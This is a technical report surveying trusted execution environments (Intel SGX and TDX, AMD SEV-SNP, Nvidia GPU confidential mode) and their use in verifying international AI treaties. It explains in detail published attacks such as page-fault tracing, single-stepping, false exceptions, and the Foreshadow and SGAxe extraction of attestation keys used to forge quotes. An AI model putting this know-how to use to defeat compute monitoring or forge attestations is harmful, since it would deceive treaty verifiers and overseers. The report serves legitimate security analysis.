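# The security record of trusted execution environments and what it means for verifying AI treaties

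## What trusted execution environments promise, and against whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read and alter the memory of every program. On a cloud server, the hypervisor, the host software that creates and runs virtual machines, can do the same to the memory of every customer's virtual machines. A TEE prevents both from doing so with the code and data it isolates. It also lets an outsider check this protection through remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the software the machine loaded.

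Much of the demand for trusted execution environments came from companies in regulated industries that wanted to rent cloud servers without trusting the cloud provider. Writers on AI governance have since proposed using the same hardware to check compliance with international agreements. A state's data centers would attest to the programs on their chips, and foreign inspectors could confirm that those programs obey the agreement without seeing the models or the users' data. How well commercial products suit that job depends on which attackers they can resist.

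Schneider, Masti and colleagues (2022) surveyed commercial and academic designs in *SoK* and found no single accepted definition of a TEE, but they identified four recurring functions: a launch that outsiders can verify, isolation while the program runs, protected input and output, and secure storage. An enclave is one protected region inside a TEE. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

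### The main designs

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect one program at a time. The developer puts the sensitive code in an enclave, and the processor blocks other software, including the operating system, from accessing it. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues at Intel explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021) that all enclaves on a machine share one memory encryption key. Access checks inside the processor, rather than encryption, keep enclaves separate from each other and from the operating system. Encryption protects data only after it leaves the chip for the memory modules.

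AMD's hardware protects a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, from the host that runs it. A customer can therefore bring an ordinary operating system and run existing programs on it. According to AMD's white paper on the SEV-SNP design (AMD 2020), the original Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) of 2016 encrypted each virtual machine's memory with its own key. SEV-ES, a year later, also encrypted the contents of the processor's registers whenever the hypervisor took over. Both assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious.

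SEV-SNP assumes that the hypervisor is malicious. The hardware keeps a table recording the owner of every 4-kilobyte page of memory that virtual machines may use, and blocks writes by anything other than the owner. A virtual machine that reads a private page should then get either the value it last wrote there or an error.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) also protect whole virtual machines. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), a study by IBM researchers, describes the TDX Module, software that Intel signs and that runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but it must go through the module to build or enter a confidential virtual machine. The TCB has many parts: the processor, the module and its loaders, the SGX enclaves that produce attestations, and all the customer's software inside the virtual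 machine. A flaw in SGX can therefore undermine the attestations of TDX machines.

Arm TrustZone, common in phones, is older and simpler. It divides the processor between a normal world, which runs the phone's operating system and apps, and a secure world, whose data the normal world cannot reach. Cheng and colleagues note that Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture adds a separate world for confidential virtual machines, with attestation.

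None of these designs by itself covers the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large AI models, because a GPU has its own cores and memory. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, introduced with the H100 and its Hopper generation, extends a confidential virtual machine onto the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the GPU still needs a TEE on the host's main processor, and that the two chips encrypt and authenticate the data and commands sent over the PCIe link between them. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

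The same paper reports that the H100's successor, the B100, encrypts both, although no cloud provider offered a B100 in confidential mode at the time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a later system with encrypted NVLink. A verifier of that system receives a TDX attestation for the virtual machine and an Nvidia attestation for the GPU. The virtual machine holds one end of its encrypted link to the GPU, so an attacker who gets inside the virtual machine also gets the model and data being sent to the GPU.

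Outsiders know less about Nvidia's system than about Intel's or AMD's. Only the GPU's kernel module is open source, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to base its account on scattered disclosures, experiments and informed guesses.

### One attestation, step by step

Cheng and colleagues describe the steps a remote verifier follows to find out what software a confidential virtual machine on a TDX server contains.

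1. While the hypervisor loads the first pages of the virtual machine, the TDX Module hashes their addresses and contents into a register. The hash, SHA-384, works as a fingerprint: changing one byte changes the result. The module locks this register when loading ends. Four more registers can record what the virtual machine loads later, such as its operating system. Each addition replaces the register's value R with SHA384(R ‖ new entry), so software can extend the record but cannot rewrite it.

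2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The virtual machine passes it to the processor and gets back a report containing the nonce, the measurements and the version numbers of the TCB. The processor authenticates the report with a secret key that stays inside the chip, which means that only the same machine can check it.

3. To make the report useful elsewhere, the virtual machine sends it to the Quoting Enclave, an SGX enclave that Intel supplies. The Quoting Enclave checks the report and signs it with the attestation key, the secret key that signs such statements. Intel calls the signed version a quote.

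4. A chain of certificates ties the attestation key to Intel. A second Intel enclave has vouched for that key with the machine's Provisioning Certification Key, and Intel has issued a certificate for the latter.

5. The verifier checks that the nonce is its own, that every signature in the chain holds up to Intel's root certificate, that Intel has revoked none of the keys, and that the TCB versions are current. Last, it compares the measurements with reference values for the software it expects.

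The fourth step depends on secrets that Intel holds. On a server with one processor package, the certification key comes from a root key in the chip's fuses. Johnson and colleagues write that Intel stores a copy of this root key, derives the certification key from it, and then issues the certificate. A server with several packages generates its root keys at random, possibly after it has left the factory, and uploads them to a registration service, which does the same.

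AMD's chain has fewer parts. A small security processor on the chip signs the report with a key that it derives from a fused secret and the firmware's version numbers. A chip with old firmware cannot produce the key for newer firmware. This supports TCB recovery, in which the vendor patches a flaw and then marks unpatched machines as untrusted in attestation.

A valid quote shows that a holder of a certified key signed a particular set of measurements. It doesn't show where the machine is or who has opened its case. Anyone who extracts an attestation key can sign whatever measurements they like, and all five of the verifier's checks will succeed.

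### How the memory encryption works

The memory modules sit outside the processor package, so anyone who can open the machine can reach them. To protect against this, the first version of SGX, for desktop and laptop chips, encrypted the enclave's memory, used integrity checks to detect altered data, and kept counters to detect old data put back in place of new. The counters formed a tree whose top level stayed on the chip.

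To confirm that a line of memory was fresh, the processor had to read nodes up the tree, and these extra reads slowed programs down. Each added level multiplied the protected memory by eight but used more memory and bandwidth. According to *SecScale* (2024), these overheads limited the protected region to between 128 and 256 megabytes.

A cloud server needs far more memory than that. Intel dropped the tree on its server processors but still encrypted memory, which let SGX scale to 512 gigabytes, according to the same paper. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the performance came at the expense of protection against hardware attacks.

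Server memory encryption uses the AES cipher in a mode called XTS, which works on blocks of 16 bytes. For a plaintext block P, the ciphertext C is

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E is AES encryption under the memory key and ⊕ is the exclusive-or operation on bits. T, the tweak, depends on the address of the block. Intel (2026), in its technical paper *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, states that the hardware produces it by encrypting the physical address under a separate tweak key.

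Nothing in the formula changes with time. If a program writes "no" to an address, overwrites it with "yes", and then writes "no" again, with the rest of the block unchanged, the key and T are the same each time, so the first and third ciphertexts are identical. The second differs because E never maps two different inputs to the same output. An observer who cannot decrypt anything still learns that the value changed and then changed back. T is different at another address, so "no" encrypts differently there, and the observer learns nothing by comparing the two locations.

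Intel compares the scheme to a codebook. Someone who watches for long enough can compile a dictionary for each of the four 16-byte blocks in a line of memory. Software can mix random data into a block, but this only makes the dictionary larger unless the random data changes at every write, which takes extra storage. AMD's first server generation used XEX, on which XTS is based, with 128-bit keys, and AMD lists 256-bit XTS from the EPYC 8004 and 9004 series onward. Longer keys are harder to guess, but writing the same data to the same address still produces the same ciphertext.

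The same formula makes replay possible. Decryption computes P = D(C ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where D is the inverse of E, so an old ciphertext restored to its old address decrypts to the old data. An attacker who has recorded a ciphertext can therefore return a block to an earlier state, whereas an invented ciphertext would decrypt to unpredictable plaintext.

Both vendors block the software versions of these attacks by other means. Intel's server chips keep an ownership mark with each line of memory. If the hypervisor reads a line that belongs to a TDX virtual machine, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. If it overwrites the line, the virtual machine's next read of it fails. AMD relies on its ownership table. SEV-SNP at first let the hypervisor read a guest's pages in encrypted form, but AMD lists "ciphertext hiding" as a feature starting with the EPYC 8005 series.

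All these checks happen inside the processor. An interposer bypasses them by sitting between the processor and its memory, where it observes or alters the signals. Researchers have used these devices to extract SGX attestation keys.

Some Intel server processors offer a stronger setting, cryptographic integrity, which stores a 28-bit authentication code with each line. A blind alteration would pass the check about once in 268 million attempts. The code covers the ciphertext, the tweak and the ownership mark, but no counter, so an attacker who records a line and its code can put both back later and pass the check.

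### What the vendors include and exclude

Schneider and colleagues sort attackers by what they control, from a neighboring enclave up through the operating system and the boot firmware. An attacker with physical access who can tap or alter the wiring between chips ranks near the top. The invasive attacker, who strips the chip layer by layer or disturbs its voltage and clock, ranks higher still. As of 2022, they knew of no TEE design that defended against invasive attackers. The table shows, based on Intel's and AMD's own documents, which attackers each company claims to defend against and which it excludes.

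| Design and document | Attack by host software | Reading memory physically | Altering memory physically | Replaying old memory physically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client SGX (Johnson and colleagues) | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Server SGX (Johnson and colleagues) | Inside | Inside only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once | Outside | Outside |
| SGX and TDX, logical integrity (Intel) | Inside | Partial, with the same limit | Outside | Outside |
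| SGX and TDX, cryptographic integrity (Intel) | Inside | Partial, with the same limit | Partial | Outside |
| SEV-SNP (AMD) | Inside | Inside for offline analysis of memory chips | Outside while the virtual machine runs | Outside while the virtual machine runs |

The remaining protection in the server designs is against an attacker who can read the memory only once, for example by pulling memory modules out of a machine and reading them elsewhere (a "cold boot" attack). AMD excludes attacks on a live memory bus on the grounds that they are very complex and need considerable local access and resources. That is a fair judgment about a rogue technician in a commercial data center, but a government running its own data center has the access and the resources.

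Physical attack is the largest exclusion, though there are others. Neither vendor guarantees availability, since the host can always switch the machine off. AMD leaves it to programmers to guard against architectural side channels, which leak information through timing, memory access patterns and similar effects. It also does not prevent an observer from using such patterns to work out which program a virtual machine is running. Cheng and colleagues place fault injection (making a processor compute wrongly on purpose) and power analysis outside TDX's threat model.

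The vendors have held to these limits when researchers tested them. After two teams attacked SGX with interposers, Intel said it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, because its memory encryption was not meant to stop such attacks. One of the teams had used its interposer for memory aliasing, which makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a bulletin on the use of this method against SEV-SNP, AMD rules out any mitigation for the same reason. AMD's list for the later EPYC 9006 series does include "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations", but gives no further detail.

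Policy writing does not always reflect these limits. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that holds digital assets for clients, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The manufacturers' own documents contradict this claim for current server processors.

### The treaty setting

In an AI treaty, the prover is the party under inspection and the verifier is the party that checks its compliance. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the adversary in commercial confidential computing as a dishonest operator who wants to cut corners. In the paper's treaty case, the adversary is a state that wants to train powerful models in secret and may have advance access to the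 data centers, influence over hardware vendors, and large intelligence services.

Server SGX grew out of nearly the opposite situation, which Johnson and colleagues describe as cloud companies wanting to host other people's work and not wanting access to it. These companies have a commercial reason to lock their server cages and watch their staff, and those measures cover much of what the hardware does not protect against. After the interposer attacks, Intel advised anyone relying on a machine to understand how its owner protects it physically, and said that owners can use their certificates to show which machines are theirs. This helps a treaty verifier little, because the owner is the prover, the party under suspicion. The prover can also take as long as it likes over an attack, and practice on identical processors that it never declares.

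The prover also has a different aim from a cloud attacker, who wants the customer's data. A state running its own models on its own machines already has the data, but needs a convincing false statement about those models and machines. A single extracted attestation key would supply one, as would a cooperative vendor. Gloria Z points out that whoever can certify a hardware key can produce valid attestations without possessing the chip, so the vendor's custody of its keys matters as much as the chip's security.

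The verifier sees only the attestations. Even an accurate attestation covers only one workload, and the hypervisor on an attested machine can start a second virtual machine that sends the verifier nothing. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second. If 1% of that capacity went to undeclared work, that work would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

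## Attacks by the operating system: page faults, interrupts and single-stepping

A state that runs its own data center chooses the operating system and hypervisor on every machine. SGX stops the operating system from reading an enclave's memory, but the enclave still needs the operating system to run. An enclave has only the privileges of an ordinary program (Nilsson, Nikbakht Bideh and Brorsson, 2020, *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX*). The operating system gives it processor time, moves its memory to disk when space runs short, and handles hardware interrupts. Each of these tasks gives the operating system some information about what the enclave is doing.

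Of the operating system's functions, memory management exposes a program the most. The operating system keeps page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical memory in 4-kilobyte pages, and it can mark any page as unavailable. If the program then accesses that page, the processor stops the program and reports a page fault. The operating system makes the page available and resumes the program. SGX adds its own check on what may use each page but leaves the page tables with the operating system. A memory access fails if either mechanism forbids it, so a hostile operating system can cause a page fault at any time.

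### Tracing a program by its pages

*Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) used page faults to extract whole documents from protected programs. The attacker first studies a copy of the program to find places where the memory it accesses depends on its data. While the protected program runs, the operating system blocks the relevant pages. At each fault it logs the page, unblocks it, blocks the previous one again and lets the program continue. SGX gives the operating system only the page number, not the position within the page, but a sequence of two or three pages was usually enough to identify a particular function call.

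The researchers tried this on the text of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, which has 39,719 words. When the FreeType font library drew the letters, each character produced its own number of faults, and the attack recovered the text perfectly in all ten runs. When the Hunspell spell checker looked up the words, the attack recovered 88% to 90% of them exactly, with help from a statistical model of English. The researchers also recovered recognizable outlines of JPEG images. Each attack needed only one run of the program. The tests used two research prototypes, one of them designed for SGX, and the researchers still described SGX processors as a future product.

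Page faults can also leak cryptographic keys. *Preventing Your Faults from Telling Your Secrets* (Shinde, Chua and colleagues, 2015) studied routines from two common libraries, OpenSSL and Libgcrypt. The faults revealed 27% of the secret bits on average, and all of them in some cases.

A small example shows how. Square-and-multiply is a standard method for raising a number g to a secret exponent. The program starts with the result 1 and reads the exponent's bits from left to right. For every bit it squares the result, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies by g. Suppose the squaring code is on page S, the multiplication code is on page M, and the loop that calls them is on page L. With the exponent 1011, which is eleven in binary, the program does the following:

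| Bit | Operations | Result so far | Pages used, apart from L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square, multiply | g | S, M |
| 0 | Square | g² | S |
| 1 | Square, multiply | g⁵ | S, M |
| 1 | Square, multiply | g¹¹ | S, M |

The operating system logs L S L M L S L S L M L S L M. Removing the L entries leaves S M S S M S M. Each S starts a new bit, which is 1 if M follows and 0 if another S follows, so the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1. The attacker recovers them without seeing any number the program computed. The visits to L separate the two consecutive squarings. If the loop shared page S, the log would be S M S M S M, and the 0 would be lost.

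### Page tables without page faults

Page faults slow a program down, and an enclave could be written to look for them. But the page tables also leak information without faults. The processor sets an "accessed" bit in a page's table entry when a program uses the page, and a "dirty" bit when the program writes to it. Operating systems need these bits to manage memory. *Frontal Attack* (2020) describes how attackers began reading them to track which pages an enclave used without causing faults.

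*Leaky Cauldron on the Dark Land* (2017) used a page channel of this kind to recover a key for EdDSA, a digital signature scheme, without the frequent interruptions that had exposed earlier attacks. It also combined information from the cache and the memory chips to monitor an enclave in units of 64 bytes, one sixty-fourth of a page. Defenses that only count faults or interruptions would miss such attacks.

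### One instruction at a time

In the example above, page tracing fails if all the code fits on one page. SGX-Step, an open-source tool from 2017, overcomes this by using the processor's timer to interrupt an enclave after every instruction.

*AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023), a study by Intel and university researchers, explained how SGX-Step's timer can reliably interrupt an enclave after a single instruction. The timing is difficult because resuming an enclave can take thousands of processor cycles, and the time varies, while a simple instruction can take less than one cycle. SGX-Step clears the accessed bit before it resumes the enclave, so the processor has to set the bit again through a slow procedure during the next instruction. On an Intel Ice Lake processor, this increased the average address lookup from 27 cycles to 666, long enough for the timer to hit the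 instruction reliably.

In the original tests, more than 97% of interrupts arrived during the first instruction. The rest arrived before the enclave had done anything, and none came too late. The accessed bit is still clear after an early interrupt, so the attacker can discard those and count instructions exactly.

Suppose that one round of square-and-multiply takes 40 instructions for a 0 and 70 for a 1. For the exponent 1011, the attacker counts 70, 40, 70, 70, even if all the code is on one page. The CopyCat attack combines such counts with page traces. According to Constable and colleagues, it extracted complete keys from several popular cryptographic libraries and defeated a compiler-based defense designed to withstand SGX-Step. Because the counts are exact, one run can be enough, so even a key that the enclave generates only once is at risk.

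Other attacks measure how long each instruction takes, which can reveal the type of instruction and the values it works on. An attacker can also hold the enclave at one instruction and repeat a measurement many times. Intel's development kit for SGX was vulnerable too. Researchers recovered a full AES key by counting the steps of a routine that measures the length of a string.

### Confidential virtual machines

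A hypervisor can interrupt a confidential virtual machine much as an operating system can interrupt an enclave. *SEV-Step* (2023) is a framework for single-stepping AMD's confidential virtual machines, and Wilke's doctoral dissertation reports that SEV-SNP is vulnerable to it. The attacker must first find the target program inside the much larger virtual machine. Researchers have done this on SEV by watching patterns of memory access.

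Intel tried to prevent single-stepping in TDX. When an interrupt stops a virtual machine, control goes first to the TDX Module, which checks how far the program has advanced and how much time has passed. If the program has barely advanced and fewer than 4,096 ticks of the processor's timestamp counter have passed, the module treats the interrupt as a possible attack. It blocks interrupts and runs a random number of further instructions, up to 32, before returning control to the hypervisor.

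*TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) got around the time check by slowing the processor. The hypervisor controls the processor's speed, but the timestamp counter ticks at a constant rate. The attack slowed a 2.8 GHz processor to 0.8 GHz, so that entering the virtual machine, running one instruction and leaving again took more than 4,096 ticks. The module then treated every interruption as normal. In a test covering 1.26 million instructions, the attack never skipped one.

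The team's other attack, StumbleStepping, exploits the countermeasure. The module runs its extra instructions one at a time and accesses a record of the virtual machine's state for each one. The hypervisor cannot read that record, but it can detect and count the accesses through the cache from another core. This count is noisier than one from true single-stepping, but repeated measurements remove the error.

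Wilke and colleagues used both methods to steal keys for ECDSA, another signature scheme. Each ECDSA signature uses a new secret number k. If h is the hash of the message, (r, s) the signature, d the private key and n a public constant, then

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n.

Anyone who learns k can solve this for d. A few bits of k from each of several signatures are also enough, although the calculation is harder. The OpenSSL and wolfSSL libraries generated k with a loop whose number of repetitions depended on the value of k. For certain elliptic curves, an unusual number of repetitions revealed the leading bits of k.

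On one 224-bit curve in OpenSSL, each useful signature leaked about 7 bits. The attacker needed 33 useful signatures, or about 231 bits in total, and had to observe 170,000 signatures over 94 minutes to find them. The StumbleStepping attack on wolfSSL took 56 minutes and 700,000 signatures. The tests used a custom program that gave the attacker the library's location in memory, which made the task easier. Some curves leaked too little to exploit.

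The attacks worked on Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors. Intel improved its detection in version 1.5.06 of the TDX Module but left StumbleStepping unfixed. According to *TDXploit* (2025), the update stopped all single-stepping attacks known at the time, but the paper then presented a new one. The new attack takes 3.7 milliseconds per step, so a million instructions would take about an hour. That is too slow to trace a long computation but fast enough for a short routine that handles a key. Combined with a cache attack, it needed only a single run to extract the secrets used to generate one-time login codes.

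### False exceptions

The operating system also notifies a program of errors, such as a division by zero, and programs often contain handlers that respond to them. *SIGY* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a hostile operating system can make an enclave run its handlers at the wrong time by reporting errors that never happened.

In one example, a Java program updates an average as new data arrives and restores the previous average if it gets an arithmetic error. The program receives the values 10, 20 and 30, but the operating system reports a false error each time, so the average stays at zero. Another attack switched off the Nginx web server's authentication by making it reload an old configuration file.

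Of the 14 systems examined for running programs in SGX, 7 were vulnerable to false signals. Intel's development kit was safe on the newer SGX 2, where the processor records inside the enclave why the enclave stopped, but SGX 1 keeps no such record. Some targets are much harder to attack than others. Changing the output of a small neural network required 186 billion false signals. Heckler and WeSee apply the same idea to confidential virtual machines.

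SIGY is a particular concern for treaty verification because it can change a program's answer. A false exception after attestation could make the software report the wrong total, even though the attestation would still be accurate.

### Constant-time code and AEX-Notify

The most thorough defense is to write constant-time code, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on secret data. In the square-and-multiply example, the program would do both operations for every bit b and then choose between the results by arithmetic:

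x = result², y = x·g, new result = b·y + (1 − b)·x.

For any four-bit exponent, the page log is now S M S M S M S M, and the number of instructions is always the same. The code does an unnecessary multiplication for each 0 in the exponent. The squaring and multiplication routines must also be constant-time. This defense does not help against attacks such as Foreshadow, which read an enclave's data from the processor's cache.

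Constant-time code is hard to get right. Earlier researchers had noticed the ECDSA leak that TDXdown exploited but dismissed it as negligible. Compilers can also add branches that the programmer did not write. Shinde and colleagues built a compiler that automatically hides a program's page accesses, but it made some programs up to 4,000 times slower. With help from developers, the overhead in the case studies fell to at most about 29%.

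AEX-Notify, the extension that Constable and colleagues designed and Intel adopted, is meant only to stop single-stepping and does not hide page accesses. After an interrupt, the processor starts a handler inside the enclave. The handler loads the memory that the next instruction needs, so that the instruction runs quickly and the timer is unlikely to interrupt it. It also adds a random delay. Intel can deliver the extension to many existing SGX processors through a microcode update. Enclaves must opt in, and a remote verifier can check that they have.

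AEX-Notify also failed to hide some of what it was supposed to hide. In *AEX-NStep*, Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues (2025) used hyperthreading to run a second thread on the same core as the enclave. By measuring how the two threads competed for the core, they could tell whether the enclave was still in the handler or had left it. They could no longer stop the enclave after exactly one instruction every time, and for one type of short instruction they managed it 45% of the time. By averaging over repeated runs, they could still attack a routine that compares two stretches of memory. They extracted an ECDSA key with a second technique, which timed interrupts to arrive only after a minimum number of instructions, so that longer and shorter branches produced different numbers of interrupts within a single run. AEX-Notify's designers had explicitly assumed that an attacker might run code on the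 neighboring thread, so this attack broke a protection they had claimed to provide. Turning off hyperthreading blocks the attack, but in a treaty the prover controls that setting, and the verifier would need proof that it is off.

### Who is responsible

Intel's developer guide states that SGX "is not designed to handle side channel attacks or reverse engineering" and leaves this protection to developers. Intel took a similar position on TDXdown. Its announcement, *TDXDown* (2024), described Intel's countermeasure as "defense-in-depth" and said the attack might make it easier to exploit flaws already present in cryptographic software. Intel rated the single-stepping flaw as low severity, with a score of 2.5 out of 10 according to heise online's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions*. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Intel considered StumbleStepping out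 of scope and gave it no CVE.

This position has a technical basis. Constable and colleagues considered several hardware changes and rejected them. Operating systems need the accessed and dirty bits, so the processor cannot stop updating them. If the page tables were moved into protected memory, the operating system could still force them out of the cache, and this too would slow the enclave's next instruction enough to interrupt it. Delaying interrupts could stop the operating system from managing the machine. The programmer also knows which data in a program is secret, but the hardware has no way to identify it.

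The argument is weaker for confidential virtual machines, whose main attraction is that customers can run existing software largely unchanged. Few programmers outside cryptography write constant-time code, and nobody is likely to rewrite an entire operating system and its applications that way.

Verification code for a treaty could be much smaller. Its developers would need to list everything the prover must not learn, starting with any signing keys, and handle those items in constant time. Random choices also need protection. If a program secretly selects 50 training records and reads only those, the page log reveals the selection. The program could instead read every record and discard the unselected ones by arithmetic, or make the prover commit to all the records before the selection, so that learning the choice no longer helps the prover. The developers should also remove unnecessary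 exception handlers and check the compiled program for branches that the compiler added.

Developers should assume that the prover has studied their program in advance. The attacks in this section generally require a copy of the code, and a treaty party would probably insist on having one before running it. Developers also depend on code they cannot rewrite, including Intel's Quoting Enclave, which holds the attestation key.

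## Secrets leaked from inside Intel processors: Foreshadow to Downfall

Constant-time code does not protect secrets if the processor itself exposes the contents of enclave memory. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers found a series of flaws in Intel processors that did this. Some attacks worked on enclaves that were not running, and several extracted the attestation key from Intel's Quoting Enclave.

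### Transient execution

Memory is slow compared with a processor core. To avoid waiting for it, the core runs later instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, and at each branch it predicts which way the program will go. If a prediction is wrong or an instruction turns out to be forbidden, the core discards the results. This discarded work is called transient execution.

The processor discards the results of transient instructions but does not undo their changes to the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a flawed processor lets a transient instruction read a secret byte whose value is 83. The attacker's next instruction, also transient, uses that byte to pick one of 256 entries in an array, which loads entry 83 into the cache. The core then detects the violation and cancels both instructions, but entry 83 stays in the cache. The attacker times a read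 of every entry and learns that the byte is 83 because that entry loads much faster than the others.

Spectre attacks make the victim's code read the secret transiently, so that code must contain a suitable sequence of instructions. Meltdown-type attacks use the attacker's own instructions and depend on the processor passing along data it should have withheld.

SgxPectre, a Spectre attack on enclaves, stole attestation keys from Intel's quoting enclaves. It exploited code patterns that *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) found in most of the toolkits for building SGX programs, including Intel's. Developers can defend against it with a compiler that inserts instructions to hold back speculation, but they have no such defense against Meltdown-type attacks, which do not depend on their code.

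### Foreshadow

Foreshadow reads from the L1 data cache, the 32-kilobyte store closest to the core, where enclave data is unencrypted. An attacker could read any physical address whose contents were in that cache.

SGX gave the attacker a way to put an enclave's secrets in the L1 cache. The operating system can move an enclave's pages out to ordinary memory and back. When a page returns, the processor decrypts it and leaves a copy in the cache. A hostile operating system could therefore choose a page, reload it and read it while the enclave was idle. It could also read the enclave's registers, because the processor saves them in enclave memory whenever the enclave is interrupted.

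In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) used the flaw to extract the attestation key from Intel's Quoting Enclave. With that key, they produced quotes that convinced a remote party that code was running in a genuine enclave, when it was running outside SGX under their control. The attack leaves no trace in typical log files, and an attacker who controls the operating system can edit the logs anyway.

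Intel confirmed that Foreshadow affected all its Core processors with SGX, naming the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations. *SGX.Fail*, a later survey by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues (2022), adds Coffee Lake. Intel's microcode update clears the L1 cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave. With only this update, an attacker on the core's second thread can still read the cache while the enclave runs, so hyperthreading also had to be off for a machine to count as fully trusted. SGX attestation reports whether hyperthreading is on. Intel fixed the flaw in the hardware of later chips.

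### The 2019 buffer attacks and CacheOut

A core also has small buffers that hold data in transit. Line fill buffers receive data from slower caches, and store buffers hold data waiting to be written. In 2019, three attacks, RIDL, ZombieLoad and Fallout, showed that a failing load could transiently receive data that another program had left in these buffers. Intel named the group microarchitectural data sampling (MDS).

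An MDS attacker cannot choose which address to read and gets whatever data passes through the processor's internal buffers. Single-stepping makes the attack more precise because the attacker can stop the enclave near an instruction that handles a secret. MDS affected Skylake, Kaby Lake and Coffee Lake, and some variants also worked on the next two designs, Coffee Lake Refresh and Whiskey Lake. Intel's updates overwrote the buffers whenever the processor switched between programs or left an enclave. Hyperthreading again had to be turned off on the vulnerable chips.

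CacheOut, disclosed in January 2020, got around the overwriting. When the L1 cache needs space, a line that a program has modified can pass through a fill buffer on its way out. The attacker waits until the processor has cleared the buffer, then fills the cache with other data, which pushes the victim's line back into the buffer. The attacker can choose which line to push out, and therefore what to read. Combined with page reloading, CacheOut was about as powerful as Foreshadow, and it worked on chips that Intel had already fixed against Foreshadow.

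CrossTalk, from the same year, found a buffer that all the cores share, so an attacker no longer needed to run code on the same core as the enclave. The buffer leaked random numbers and the output of the instruction that generates an enclave's keys. Intel's update let only one core use the buffer at a time and cleared it between uses.

### How SGAxe obtained an attestation key

In *SGAxe*, van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues (2020) used CacheOut to test how one leak would affect the rest of the SGX system. They targeted a desktop with a Core i9-9900K (a Coffee Lake Refresh chip) and every update then available. Intel's attestation server rated the machine as trusted.

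On such a machine, the operating system stores the attestation key encrypted on disk. The key that decrypts it, called a sealing key, is derived from a secret in the chip's fuses, a security version number and the identity of the company that signed the enclave. The Quoting Enclave recomputes the sealing key when needed and erases it immediately after use.

The researchers therefore had to capture the sealing key while it was in memory. They used page faults to follow the Quoting Enclave and stopped it just after it expanded the sealing key into the round keys that AES encryption uses. They never resumed it, so no code inside the enclave could interfere. CacheOut correctly recovered an average of 148.6 of the 176 bytes of round keys. Each round key follows from the previous one by a fixed rule, so the researchers could find and correct the wrong bytes by checking the keys against each other.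 The correction took seconds on a laptop, and the researchers used the corrected key to decrypt the attestation key.

The researchers then signed a quote for an enclave that did not exist, with "This enclave should not be trusted" in the field for the hash of its code, and Intel's server returned "OK". They also made a second machine, which had failed attestation because of a flaw in its graphics unit, pass as the first.

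### Why the key is worth more than the data

A stolen attestation key exposes more than the contents of one enclave, because its holder can vouch for software that has no protection at all. *SGX.Fail* demonstrated this with an emulator that runs production enclaves as ordinary software on almost any processor, including AMD, Arm and Apple chips, and signs their quotes with a stolen key. A remote service that checks the quote then sends its secrets to the emulator and trusts the answers, though whoever runs the emulator can read those secrets and change those answers.

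SGX's original signature scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), made such a theft harder to contain. EPID is a group signature scheme, meant to let a chip prove that it is genuine without identifying itself. Each chip has its own private key, but a single public key verifies signatures from the whole group, which can contain millions of chips.

EPID has two modes. In the unlinkable mode, a verifier cannot tell whether two signatures came from the same chip, so quotes supposedly from 100 machines could all have been signed with one stolen key. In the pseudonymous mode, the verifier can recognize repeated signatures from one chip without learning which chip it is.

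This undermines the obvious precaution of using several enclaves and taking a majority vote. The plan for Town Crier, a service that supplies blockchain programs with data from websites, was to use such a vote to protect against the compromise of a single enclave. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that an attacker with one key could cast all the votes in the unlinkable mode.

Van Bulck and colleagues wrote that the keys they extracted "affect millions of devices". That is true of the unlinkable mode, but Intel did not recommend it as the default, and a service that used pseudonyms could limit the damage.

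Revoking stolen EPID keys also slowed attestation, because the work of verifying a signature grows with the number of revoked keys in its group. *SGX.Fail* calculated that, at 5 milliseconds per key, about 720,000 revoked keys would make one attestation take an hour. An attacker could try to disable attestation for a whole group by stealing and publishing that many keys, at an estimated cost of $36 million.

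TDX's attestation chain includes a certificate for each machine, which removes the problem of counting. A treaty verifier could require a separate certificate from every declared server and check for duplicates. But a state that stole one declared server's key could still forge everything that server reports.

### Load Value Injection

Load Value Injection (LVI), also from 2020, used the same leaky buffers as MDS, but to insert data into an enclave instead of reading data out. The attacker puts a chosen value in a buffer and causes one of the enclave's own loads to fail, so the enclave transiently receives that value. If the enclave then uses the value as an address, it reads from the location the attacker chose and leaves a trace in the cache.

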